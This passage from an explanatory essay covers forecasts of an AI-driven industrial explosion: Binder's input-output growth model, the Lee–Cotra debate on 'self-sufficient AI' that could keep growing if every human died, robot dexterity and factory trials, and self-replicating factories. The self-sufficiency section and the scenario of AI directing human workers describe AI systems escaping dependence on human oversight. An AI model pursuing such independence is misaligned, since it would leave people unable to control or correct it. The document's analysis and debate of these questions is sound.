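With invented values of a = 0.5, b = 0.7 and d = 0.1, the growth rate is 0.5/0.7 − 0.1, or about 61% a year. An industry producing 100 units a year would use up 50 of them and own 70 units of equipment. It would use another 7 units to replace worn equipment and have 43 left, which is 61% of 70. This is a continuous rate, because new equipment immediately starts making more equipment. The industry therefore grows by about 85% over a year and doubles in 0.69/0.61, or about 1.1 years.

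The result depends heavily on b. If the industry needed twice as much equipment for the same output, growth would fall to about 26% a year and doubling would take 2.7 years. The formula doesn't include labour. In today's economy, 61% more equipment would need many more workers, who don't exist, so building it would make little sense. Binder notes that people instead consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and that most investment goes to replacing what has worn out.

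### From one industry to 402

The real calculation uses input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. They record how much every industry buys from every other. The latest detailed American tables describe 2017 and cover 402 industries, of which the technical series uses the 398 it can match on both sides of the table. Other official data show how much equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out.

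With many industries, x becomes a list of outputs, and tables of numbers A, B and W replace the single values for inputs, equipment and wear:

x = Ax + Wx + gBx

The task is to find the mix of industries that can keep growing together at the highest rate g. For example, if machine builders could double every six months but power stations only every two years, the new machines would soon have no electricity. It would be better to make fewer machines at first and put more steel and labour into power stations. Von Neumann also worked out how to find this rate.

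Binder then adds the cost of replacing workers. He assumes a robot that costs $30,000 and works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour. It does about $260,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. The robots also need computing power. This table gives the doubling times that follow from his growth rates, in years, with each row adding to the one above:

| Assumption | Factories run as they do now | Factories run day and night, with maintenance stops |
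|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Construction takes time | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The same method gives similar results for other rich countries, although the data are coarser. Free labour would allow doubling times from 1.0 years (France and Finland) to 1.8 years (Germany), excluding Britain and Ireland, whose figures Binder considers unreliable.

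In the fastest-growing mix, construction makes up about 20% of output instead of 5%, machinery 17% instead of 1%, and robot manufacturing only 1.4%. The system mostly has to copy buildings, machine tools and metalworks, so very cheap robots wouldn't speed up its growth much.

Very expensive robots and chips could slow growth considerably. Binder claims in his essay that even a tenfold increase in their cost would make no significant difference. In his technical series, however, the doubling time rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years if robots are ten times as expensive and need ten times as much computing, assuming factories are run as they are now. He also bases his figure for computing power on an estimate of what it takes to match a human brain, which could be wrong by much more than a factor of ten. In a discussion below *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he accepts that a thousandfold increase could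 be a strong drag on growth, but he expects costs to fall quickly.

### Delays and the slow start

A factory contributes nothing while it is under construction, and this matters more in a fast-growing economy. Suppose an industry would grow at a rate r if its equipment were ready at once, but everything takes L years to enter service. The equipment that starts work today came from the smaller economy of L years ago, so the growth rate is

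g = r e^(−gL)

Because g is on both sides of the equation, a computer can find it by trial and error. If r is 0.61, a delay of six months reduces g to 0.48 and lengthens the doubling time from 1.1 to 1.4 years. A delay of two years reduces g to 0.32 and lengthens the doubling time to 2.2 years. Better equipment helps less when delays are long. With a two-year delay, doubling r raises g only from 0.32 to 0.47.

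Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Binder uses an average delay of six months for buildings, which corresponds to about a year of construction because many materials arrive late in the project and wait less time. Assuming that robots could build this fast everywhere is optimistic but not outlandish.

More importantly, the yearly doubling applies only to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The American economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* works out the fastest way to change the mix without reducing what people consume today. Machinery and metals output could double within months, but electricity and other utilities would take much longer, because they are already large and need a lot of equipment.

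If factories ran as they do now, utilities would take 4.3 years to double the first time, 1.9 years the second and 1.5 years the third. Running day and night would shorten the first doubling to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays and higher consumption would lengthen it again to four or five. Millions of new robots might appear while the electricity supply grew no faster than 20 or 30% a year, and yearly doubling would come only later.

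Binder also expects automated industry to find faster methods than those of 2017. It wouldn't need offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments. It could also use cheap equipment that wears out sooner, since a machine designed to last 30 years makes little sense in an economy that doubles every year. With cheap robot labour, some old methods might be better than new ones. A 1947 steel mill, for example, could be a better investment than a modern one. American industry has spent decades replacing workers with machines, so it now needs more equipment for each unit of output, and the highest growth rate it could reach with free labour has fallen by more than half since 1947. After combining several such changes, Binder's central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months. This estimate is less secure than his yearly figure because it depends on guesses about how much each change would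 save.

### What follows from the calculation

The calculation suggests that if machines could do all the work in manufacturing, construction, mining and utilities, and their owners reinvested most of the output, the system could double every one to two years using existing methods, once it had the right mix of industries. It would not need to automate other work, such as childcare. The economists Trammell and Korinek likewise find that automating production would raise growth dramatically, even without automated research.

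A shortage of materials probably wouldn't prevent the first few doublings. Mining is only about 1% of output, so Binder's estimate of the growth rate changes little even if ores become much harder to extract. Oil is the exception, because cheap reserves would run out after the economy had grown several times. Switching to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years at today's costs.

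Binder assumes that AI can do all that work, and the tables provide no evidence about whether it can. His argument for the assumption is that machinery can already do skilled work when something competent controls it. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and surgeons have operated through machines. He argues that an AI system able to do every remote job could control such machinery. He acknowledges that current systems are not close to this, and other researchers doubt that machines will replace human workers so completely. A forum post sharing Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, includes the fair comment that his work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is.

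The model also assumes closure. It treats the United States as a closed economy in which an expanding industry could make everything it needs at American costs. It records spending by industry, so a single machine that few companies can build may be hidden within a large category. One reader of the technical series suspected that advanced chip production, with its long lead times, would slow everything else. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment required and that building more capacity could compensate for the delays, but said he hadn't investigated this in detail.

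Another assumption is that doubling every input doubles output, however large the economy gets. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticises earlier forecasts of explosive growth for relying on a model with this assumption. The one-industry formula also makes it, since output is always equipment divided by b. The assumption is reasonable for a second steel mill beside the first, but less certain for the thousandth. A 2023 review, *Explosive growth from AI automation*, similarly warns against high confidence in predictions of explosive growth, because they extend growth models well beyond the conditions in which anyone has seen them work. The review counts growth of more than 30% a year as explosive, and Binder's central figures are roughly two to four times that.

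### If some tasks resist automation

One objection is that industry might automate nearly everything and still be held back by the few jobs that only people can do. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call such tasks weak links and argue that they can limit explosive growth.

Binder replies that automation would free people from other work, so many more of them could do the tasks that remain. Suppose people still have to do one task in 20. If the workers from the other 19 move to that one, production can grow 20-fold before it runs out of people. At one doubling a year, this would take a little over four years, and Binder thinks AI would probably have learned the remaining tasks by then.

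The reply works best when the remaining tasks are few and easy to learn. If people had to do one task in four, production could grow only fourfold, which takes two doublings. The 20-fold figure also assumes that anyone can do the remaining work. A warehouse worker who loses a job to a robot may be able to learn to inspect welds, but probably can't learn to repair a chip-making machine within a year. If the last tasks needed skills like that, a shortage of qualified people could slow growth long before the economy was 20 times larger.

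## The view that machines will keep needing people

Binder's answer to the weak-link objection works only if few tasks are left to humans and machines soon learn those too. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks machines could take decades to learn the last tasks. In 2026 he debated this with Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, both expect AI to take over a great deal of physical work, but they disagree about whether it will soon take over all of it.

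The milestone under debate was self-sufficient AI, which Cotra (2026) had defined in *Self-sufficient AI* as a population of AI systems, together with the chips, power stations, factories, mines and robots it depends on, that could keep growing even if every human suddenly died. Just to stay switched on, it would have to keep repairing its buildings and power lines. To grow, it would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make the wafers into chips, and build somewhere to house and power them. Automated industry as a whole would then be replicating itself without human labour.

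A population of machines isn't self-sufficient if AI systems could run power stations but people still run them all. Cotra expects the gap between ability and use to be short, because AI companies and chip makers would hurry to automate, and she doubts that regulation or physical obstacles would delay them by more than a couple of years. The machines don't have to be efficient to be self-sufficient. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which removing all the people from an industry no longer cuts its output to zero. A self-sufficient population could lose 90% of its output when the people disappeared, as long as the remaining 10% kept it growing.

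Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and probably will within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

### Hands and touch

Lee starts with the human hand, which is full of touch sensors and can make very precise movements. Robots can dance fairly easily but have trouble picking something up without crushing it. Cotra agrees that today's humanoid robots aren't very useful. She suspects their software limits them more than their bodies do, as it did with self-driving cars. If so, better software could make existing robots much more useful. Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg take the same view in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, though they work for Physical Intelligence, a company that develops such software.

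Rodney Brooks, whose companies made the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot, makes a more detailed argument about touch in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He criticises the plan of companies such as Tesla and Figure to train humanoids on videos of people at work. The companies hope to repeat the success of speech recognition, image labelling and language models, which all learned from huge collections of examples. Brooks points out that in all three cases engineers had prepared the data carefully, drawing on older technology for recording sounds, pictures and words and reproducing them for people elsewhere. Speech recognition, for instance, usually starts with sound that has been cut into short slices and split into frequency bands, using methods that grew out of telephone networks. But nobody routinely records what a hand feels and plays it back to someone else,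 so engineers don't know what touch data a robot should learn from.

Brooks illustrates the importance of touch with two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she needs four times as long, although she can still see the match and feel with the rest of her hand. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 pressure receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks also thinks that people plan a series of small actions and use touch to adjust the plan, whereas the usual training methods teach a robot to go straight from what it senses now to its next movement. He concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. (He isn't a neutral observer, since his current company makes wheeled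 warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment.)

A reader objected that one woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that she is a law clerk, and that her dexterity is very different from the dexterity factory work requires.

The best evidence against Brooks's view is a set of experiments. Brooks had cited 15 everyday challenges set by his colleague Benjie Holson, such as spreading peanut butter and opening a door with a key. Holson expected them to take years. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months. The robots used cameras and simple pincer grippers. Holson admits in Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* that he was wrong to think spreading peanut butter required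 force feedback or using a key required a hand with many fingers.

Physical Intelligence's own *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports a more modest average success rate of 52%, after less than nine hours of extra data for most tasks. The researchers hadn't tried to make the robots as reliable as possible. A standard vision-and-language model trained on the same tasks, but without the company's earlier large-scale training on robot data, never succeeded. This supports Cotra, because the improvement came from better software. But the robot's body also limited what it could do. The gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and the robot could peel an orange only with a tool. Holson's original rules, published in IEEE Spectrum, forbid tools for that task because it is meant to test fingertips that are both strong and precise.

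So robots can do more without a sense of touch than Brooks and Holson expected. The experiments don't settle whether robots can learn only from videos of people, the idea Brooks mainly criticized, because Physical Intelligence relied on data from robots. A 52% success rate would also be too low to be useful on most production lines.

### Wear and repair

Lee considers durability another huge obstacle. A prototype humanoid might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge, and need repair after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals its own small injuries. He cites Starship, whose delivery robots are little more than boxes on wheels. Six years earlier they had worked so well that he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects this is because of repairs, thin profit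 margins and the human labour the robots still need.

Durability also affects how many people a robot workforce needs. Suppose a million robots each break down once a week, and each repair takes a technician two hours. That is two million hours of work a week, enough for 50,000 full-time technicians. If each robot broke down once a year, about 1,000 technicians would be enough. Robots could eventually do the repairs themselves, but only if they had the dexterity.

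Cotra replies by suggesting that if robots had bodies that everyone accepted as good enough, and production doubled every year, we should extrapolate the trend, as we do for solar panels. Lee agrees that costs fall predictably once mass production begins. He thinks progress on repairs is much harder to predict, and compares it to Waymo's self-driving software, which handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago but then took an unpredictable amount of time to handle the rest.

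Cotra's and Lee's forecasts differ partly because they have different numbers of robots in mind. Cotra puts current production at thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year. If factories made 10,000 in the first year and doubled their output every year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years, and would pass 100 million in the 14th year and a billion in the 17th, not counting breakdowns. That fits well with Lee's estimate that it will take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion robots. But Cotra thinks that millions of bodies could sustain an AI population of reasonable size, and factories would reach that number within ten years. Lee also expects this growth to start later, because he doesn't think a good enough prototype exists yet.

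Another reason for Cotra's shorter forecast is that very intelligent AI might skip humanoids and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that enough smart AI would probably find some way to replace the human body, but he thinks it could take decades, since engineers who can build aeroplanes still can't build a bird.

### Know-how that nobody has written down

Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings prevent a certain fault in a certain machine, and much of this isn't in any book. Economists and engineers call this unwritten knowledge tacit knowledge.

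Cotra answers that companies would train AI systems on this work before the experts were gone, because automating it would be profitable. She also answers that AI might become so good at learning that it could manage without the experts, by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first, and improving through trial and error. She expects AI to take over AI research before it takes over industry, and expects the resulting systems to learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need.

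Clara Collier, who moderated the exchange, added that demand for chips is growing and that the United States lacks trained people to make them, so the incentive to automate seems strong. Lee wasn't sure, and said he didn't know the industry well enough to have a strong view. He suspected that chip factories had already automated most routine work and that the remaining workers are there to deal with machine breakdowns.

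Cotra's first answer is good for faults that happen every week, since an AI system could watch experts fix them hundreds of times. It is weaker for a fault that happens once in five years on one type of machine, because there may be only a handful of examples to learn from. For rare faults, her forecast depends on her second answer, which nobody can test until such AI exists. But Lee's scenario, in which experts vanish overnight, is also harsher than what would probably happen, since experts who leave gradually can train their replacements.

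### How many people would be left

Some jobs are rare and widely scattered, such as replacing cables on telephone poles or running them through crawl spaces. Lee argues that even if robots do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody has to be there to do the other 1%. Binder's reply to the weak-link objection assumes that people can move to wherever they are still needed, but they can't be at every mine at once.

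Keeping people on call takes far more of them than the work itself does. Suppose 20,000 remote sites each need someone available day and night. A week has 168 hours, so each site needs about four people working 40 hours each, or 80,000 people across all sites. If people do 1% of the work, the staff at each site are busy for a combined 14 minutes or so a day.

Cotra expects general-purpose robots to solve this. Engineers automated arithmetic and chess one at a time, but language models learned to write code, answer history questions and hold conversations at about the same time, because they trained on a broad mixture of text. She expects robots trained on a broad mixture of physical tasks to handle rare ones in a similar way. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that thousands of self-driving trucks already work in remote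 mines with minimal human oversight. This gives her view some support, but driving a truck is a mine's most repetitive job, and Lee's argument is about the unusual ones.

Lee and Cotra also disagree about a halfway stage in which AI directs human workers, as Davidson and Hadshar imagine, but needs them only for what robots can't do. Lee thinks this would be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots would need only thousands of people. Lee thinks the number of people would be much higher, perhaps tens or even hundreds of millions, though he admits he doesn't know.

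Lee and Cotra differ partly because they are counting different things. Lee means a modern civilisation with all its products, while Cotra means only the chips, electricity and robots that AI needs, and the industries that supply them. Collier doubted that anyone could separate these from the rest of the economy. Cotra expects a period when nobody knows whether the AI population is self-sufficient, because a few people will still be doing some jobs and it won't be clear how hard they would be to replace.

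### What robots do in factories

The best-documented trial of humanoids in a factory took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in 2025. It used two robots, according to Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025). The robots took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a fixture, where ordinary industrial robots welded them.

The detailed numbers come from the manufacturer. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* claims that the robots worked for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts. A full load was three parts, so they completed about 30,000 loads, or one per car. BMW required a load every 84 seconds. At that speed 30,000 loads would take 700 hours, so the robots averaged a little over half the required rate. They may have been slow, or the line may have often stopped for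 other reasons.

Figure aimed for more than 99% of loads to be correct and for no human interventions during a shift, but it published only these targets, not the results. Even at 99%, the robots would have got about 300 loads wrong, or two or three per shift. The company reports "minimal hardware failures", also without a number, and says the forearm failed most. It has since redesigned the wrist electronics. The ten-hour shifts reflected the batteries' limits, according to The Truth About Cars' *BMW Expands Implementation Of Humanoid Robots*.

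BMW Group confirms the 30,000 cars, although it counts ten months and Figure counts eleven. It has since brought in Figure's next model to sort parts and extended its trials to Germany with another manufacturer's robots. BMW's decision to continue suggests it was satisfied, but doesn't show that the robots cost less than the workers. According to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW*, the new robots do only repetitive or physically demanding tasks for now.

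Rivière and Denain assessed robots on other industrial work in February 2026, using company demonstrations, published research and interviews with roboticists:

| Robot and task | Performance | Human help |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Vulcan picks and stows warehouse items | Close to human speed | A person handles items it can't |
| Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes | Apparently faster than people | An employee brings it to the right place |
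| Figure's humanoid sorts packages | Claimed 95% accuracy in a one-hour video, at about a quarter of human speed | It recovered from its own mistakes |
| CATL's humanoids plug connectors into battery packs | Claimed 99% reliability at human speed | Unclear |

According to roboticists, warehouse robots such as Vulcan and Stretch succeed more than 99% of the time. Both match Lee's description of specialised robots that do most of a job and leave the rest to a person. CATL's claim would be the most impressive if independent tests confirmed it, because the connectors hang on flexible cables that twist and sag.

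Assembly, which robots would need in order to build other robots, is much less advanced. No robot had tried to connect all the cables inside a PC case. In the closest attempt at assembling IKEA furniture, the robot could handle only one type of plank, and a person drove in the screws. Rivière and Denain think the main problem is transfer, since a robot trained on one lock or one kind of plank usually hasn't shown that it can handle another. They worry less about speed. Robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but they can work 20 hours a day. The longer hours only partly make up for the slower pace, since even a robot that is three times slower does less than seven hours' worth of human work in 20 hours.

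The Japanese manufacturer Fanuc has used robot arms to build robots since 2001, reportedly for up to a month at a time without supervision. These arms repeat programmed movements in surroundings people have arranged for them, so they don't need the general ability that Cotra and Lee are debating. Figure announced in 2025 that its humanoids would help build more humanoids at its own factory, but this plan is not evidence of how much of the work they can do.

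### What would change their minds

At the end of the exchange, Cotra and Lee say what they would watch over the next two or three years. Cotra would look at how quickly robot hands are improving and how many humanoid robots are coming out of factories. She also wants to know whether anyone could build an excellent hand for $100 million. If so, the obstacle is cost, which tends to fall with experience. If general-purpose robot software stopped improving, she would expect self-sufficiency through robots to take longer.

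Lee would watch the number of humanoids, their abilities, and above all their cost and how easy they are to repair. If their numbers grew rapidly, he would accept that he was wrong, even if their hands stayed clumsy, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. A cheap robot that ran for a year without repair would therefore matter more to him than Physical Intelligence's success with pincer grippers.

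Cotra also wants somebody to map the whole chain of AI production, from mines to data centres, and count the people who are essential to it. She guesses that there are tens of millions today. She would regard any fall in that number as progress, whatever kind of robot caused it, but the kind would matter to Lee. If factories automated quickly but bought few humanoids, he would take it as a sign that people still had an essential role.

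## Can machines make all their own parts?

Machines that could do every job in a factory would still need parts, tools and materials to build a second factory. Binder's growth model assumes that industry can make all of these itself. That assumption is roughly fair for an economy as large as America's, but much less obvious for a factory on the Moon or a robot on a workbench.

Freitas and Merkle suggest a test. Take the whole system apart, down to the last screw, and ask whether it could have made every piece. If so, it has parts closure. To copy itself, it also needs three broader kinds of closure:

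- **Matter closure:** it can do everything to materials that building itself requires, from digging up ore to final assembly.
- **Energy closure:** it can generate enough energy in forms it can use, such as electricity for motors and heat for furnaces.
- **Information closure:** it can direct the whole process without instructions from outside.

The seal robots of October 2026 had no closure of any kind, since people supplied the modules, the batteries and the steering. A closed system can still take in ore and sunlight, but it has to collect them itself.

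NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a 1980 summer study, adds the practical questions of whether the system can make every kind of part, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. Suppose a factory has plenty of steel, and its only lathe can cut every shaft a copy needs. If the cutting takes three years and the lathe wears out in two, the factory still can't replicate.

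### Why 95% may not be enough

Several studies before NASA's concluded that a factory in space could make 90 to 96% of what it needed. Engineers call the rest "vitamin parts", by analogy with vitamin C, which people need in small amounts but can't make. Typical examples are microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

These percentages are useful for working out transport costs. A lunar factory that makes 96% of its own mass needs a twenty-fifth as much material from Earth as one that makes nothing. But they don't measure independence. A factory that can make 950 of the 1,000 kinds of part in its design can't complete a second factory unless it gets the other 50 from elsewhere. Measuring by mass can be even more misleading, because a few grams of chips may control tonnes of machinery.

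Making the missing parts requires new tools, and those tools contain parts of their own. To make ball bearings, for example, a factory needs a grinding machine, whose spindle turns on precision bearings. It also needs a furnace to harden the steel, and the furnace needs a heat-resistant lining.

Whether this chain ends depends on how many new kinds of part each existing kind requires. If a design starts with N kinds and each one requires r new kinds on average, the total is

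N + rN + r²N + … = N / (1 − r)

as long as r is less than 1. A design with 1,000 kinds grows to 2,000 if r is 0.5, to 10,000 if r is 0.9, and to 100,000 if r is 0.99. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends, and the system can't achieve closure.

Georg von Tiesenhausen and Wesley Darbro, two NASA engineers, argued in 1980 that the list of machines needed to make every part must end. The world's machines contain a finite number of kinds of parts, and one machine can make many of them. A lathe, for example, can cut shafts for pumps, motors and other lathes. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the list is short.

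Microchips are the hardest parts to make. A chip-making machine may weigh several tonnes but contain only a few ounces of chips, a ratio Freitas and Merkle put at about 35,000 to 1. If each factory had to make its own chips, every copy would need this heavy equipment. One chip plant could instead supply a thousand factories, but then only the whole group could replicate, not a single factory by itself.

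### What goes into one robot module

The module that Zhang and colleagues used for robotic budding shows how long these chains are. It has two frames, two servos (motors that turn to a set angle), ten magnets, a battery and a controller.

The frames are the easiest parts to make. Zhang and colleagues don't name the material, but a small workshop could print such frames in plastic or cut them from sheet metal. It could also melt down scrap for material, but new plastic or metal would have to come from a chemical plant or a smelter.

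The battery is a 7.4-volt lithium-polymer pack, which normally means two cells in series. Each cell contains a lithium compound on aluminium foil, graphite on copper foil, a thin porous plastic sheet between them, and a lithium salt in a solvent or gel. Moisture ruins the salt, so assembly takes place in very dry air. A well-equipped workshop could assemble a cell from purchased materials, but refining the lithium and making the foils and plastic film take a large industry. A lead-acid battery would be much easier for the workshop to make, but it would weigh several times as much for the same energy, and the module has to lift its own weight.

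The magnets are made of neodymium, iron and boron. Neodymium occurs in ore with other rare-earth metals that behave almost identically, so refineries separate them in hundreds of repeated chemical steps. Manufacturers then turn the neodymium into metal, melt it with iron and boron, and grind the alloy into a fine powder without exposing it to air. They press the powder in a magnetic field, bake it, coat it and magnetise it. A workshop could make weaker magnets by binding purchased powder or by using ferrite, a ceramic based on iron oxide, but the modules might then not hold together as the robot walks.

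A workshop with a lathe and a milling machine could make much of a servo, including its gears, shaft and casing, and its coils could be wound by hand. The workshop would still need copper wire with a thin, even coating of insulation, and usually bearings and a chip for the control circuit.

The controller, an Arduino Nano ESP32, is a small circuit board whose main chip has millions of transistors. The chip starts as quartz, which furnaces turn into silicon. Chemical plants purify the silicon until fewer than one atom in a billion is foreign. Other factories grow it into a single crystal, slice it into wafers, and build the circuits in hundreds of steps, using patterned light, corrosive gases and extremely pure water. Hobbyists have made very simple chips from purchased silicon wafers, but a chip like this one needs a large industry.

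Counting only these main components, the module has 16 parts. A workshop that could make all but the controller would score 15 out of 16, or 94%, but would still have no working module. Its score by mass would probably be higher, since the board weighs only a few grams. If it couldn't make the servos' chips either, its score by part count would fall to 13 out of 16, or 81%, although the missing technology is the same.

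### NASA's lunar factory

The 1980 summer study produced the best-known design for a factory that would make all its own parts. A 100-tonne "seed" would land on the Moon, unpack itself over a year into a disc 120 metres across, and then make 100 tonnes of its own components a year. Mining robots would bring soil to a chemical plant, and the extracted materials would pass through a workshop to an assembly hall. A roof of solar cells would supply about 1.7 megawatts.

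These numbers are rough. NASA's team chose 100 tonnes partly because a few Apollo-sized launches could carry it and partly because officials had already used the figure in public. The one-year replication time was also an assumption. When the team estimated each subsystem separately, the totals ranged from 63 to 146 tonnes and from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. The team did have some technical basis for not going much smaller, because the chemical plants, at 1,250 kilograms each, were already close to the smallest practical size of about 1,000 kilograms.

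According to Freitas and Merkle, the team aimed for a design that could supply all its own materials, parts and energy, but allowed for control from Earth. The design included a 7-tonne chip plant. To keep everything else simple, the team used only four of the roughly 300 manufacturing processes in common use: casting in plaster moulds, depositing metal vapour, drawing fibres from molten rock, and cutting with lasers.

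*LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the study, checks whether this would be fast enough. If an average part weighed 100 grams, the seed would contain about a million parts. To make that many in a year, one robot would have to prepare moulds for a batch of 100 parts every 52 minutes, or about 30 seconds per part. That seems possible if most of the parts are simple. The appendix also assumes only about a thousand kinds of part, which looks low for a factory with furnaces, lasers, robots and a chip plant. A single car has 3,000 to 4,500 parts, though many of those are identical.

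More importantly, the team did not list the parts. The appendix estimates that doing so would take tens of thousands of hours even for a simple system, and offers only a "plausibility argument" that four processes could make everything. The study also concluded that importing the last 5 to 10% might be cheaper than making it.

### How the choice of materials affects closure

The team did calculate whether lunar soil contains the right elements. Freitas and Zachary (1981) give the method. For each element n,

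Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ Iₙ)

where Oₙ is the element's share of the finished product by mass, Iₙ is its share of the soil, and Eₙ is the fraction that the chemical plant manages to extract, which they took to be 0.93. Rₙ is then the number of kilograms of soil needed for each kilogram of product.

If 1% of a machine is copper, for example, O is 0.01. Average soil from the Moon's dark plains contains only 14.4 parts per million of copper, so R is about 750. With aluminium wire instead, R is less than 0.2, because the soil is 6.8% aluminium. Obtaining the neodymium for a kilogram of neodymium magnet would take about 7.5 tonnes of soil.

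If the plant can extract all the elements from the same soil, the scarcest one relative to demand decides how much it must process. The study compared three lists of materials:

| What the factory's materials resemble | Elements | Soil per kilogram for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| Everything American industry used in the 1970s | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| Average American use of non-fuel resources | 28 | 1,631 kg |
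| The simplified lunar factory | 18 | 45 kg |

All three reach 90% closure with only 2 to 14 kilograms of soil, so they differ mainly in how much the last 10% requires. To make 100 tonnes of itself a year, the simplified factory would have to process 4,500 tonnes of soil, whereas one that used the same mix of materials as American industry would need about 300,000. Choosing the right materials therefore matters at least as much as building better robots. But the calculation shows only that the soil contains the necessary elements, not that a small factory could turn them into bearings and chips.

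### A printer that makes some of its own parts

RepRap, which the British engineer Adrian Bowyer started in 2005, is the best-known working machine of this kind. It is a 3D printer that melts plastic and lays it down in layers, and it can print many of the plastic parts that hold another RepRap together. IEEE's *Self-replicating Machines* says it can make "a substantial fraction of its own parts" but gives no percentage, which would depend heavily on whether screws were counted.

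RepRap doesn't print its motors, its electronics, or the metal parts that guide its movement and melt the plastic. Someone also has to assemble it. It has made 3D printers easier to copy, but only for people who can order the remaining parts from ordinary factories.

### Ellery's simpler parts

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, wants to print the parts that RepRap leaves out. In *Are self replicating machines feasible*, he requires a replicating factory to make all its components and every tool needed to make them. He looks for older or simpler technology that can do the same jobs as today's industry, rather than trying to fit that industry into a small space.

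Electric motors are central to his plan. Diggers, pumps, robot arms and 3D printers are all largely motors in different arrangements, so a factory that can make motors and the circuits to control them can make most of its own machinery. His group's *Experiments in 3D Printing Electric Motors* (June 2025) reports a 3D-printed motor. The group printed the rotating core from plastic filled with iron particles, and made the magnets by gluing magnetic powder together layer by layer. The coils were thin layers of copper.

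The motor ran, but poorly, because a good motor needs many closely packed turns of wire and the printed coils had too few. It was still an advance on earlier "printed" motors, which according to Ellery's group used ready-made magnets or coils. But people assembled it, and at least some of its material was commercial filament, not material made from lunar soil.

Electronics are further behind. In *Steps towards 3d-printable spacecraft as a byproduct of self-replication technology*, Ellery considered a chip plant prohibitive and proposed vacuum tubes instead. Vacuum tubes, which early computers used, control a current with heated metal parts inside an airless glass container. In an interview for *Researchers Developing Self-Replicating 3D Printers for the Moon*, he said the tubes need only nickel, tungsten, glass and Kovar, an alloy of iron, nickel and cobalt that expands with heat about as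 much as glass does. Because a neural network would be easier to print than a conventional computer, his group has also built a small trial one and used it to steer a rover.

Ellery said that all these materials could be made on the Moon, but tungsten would be difficult to get from ordinary soil. NASA's average for lunar soil is 0.36 parts per million, so a gram of tungsten would take about 3 tonnes of soil. His later *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) adds material from asteroids to reach full closure. It also proposes nuclear power from lunar resources to keep the factory running through the lunar night. At NASA's average concentration for uranium, a kilogram would take about 1,300 tonnes of soil. Both plans would need much richer deposits.

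Progress has been slow. In an earlier interview, *Self-Replicating 3D Printers Could Build Moon Bases, Fight Global Warming*, Ellery expected a fully working printed motor within months and expected the electronics to take much longer. Carleton University lists work from 2024 on extracting aluminium from imitation lunar soil, and in mid-2026 it still described the self-replicating machine as in development. Ellery's group has separate pieces of hardware, but no machine that turns soil into motors.

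Other designers accept that their machines will need imported parts. In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020), a spacecraft makes much of its own structure but carries circuits, power cables and electrical parts from Earth. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) describes a space industry that starts with imports and gradually stops needing them. Its first machines would make cruder ones out of poor local materials, and each later generation would improve on the one before. Such an industry might never copy itself exactly, even after it could make everything it needed.

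### A metallurgist's objections

Marinko (2026) argues in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* that most designers pay too little attention to how rock would be turned into parts. Marinko, who has worked in industrial process engineering, mainly criticizes the idea of a probe that lands on an asteroid and builds a copy of itself.

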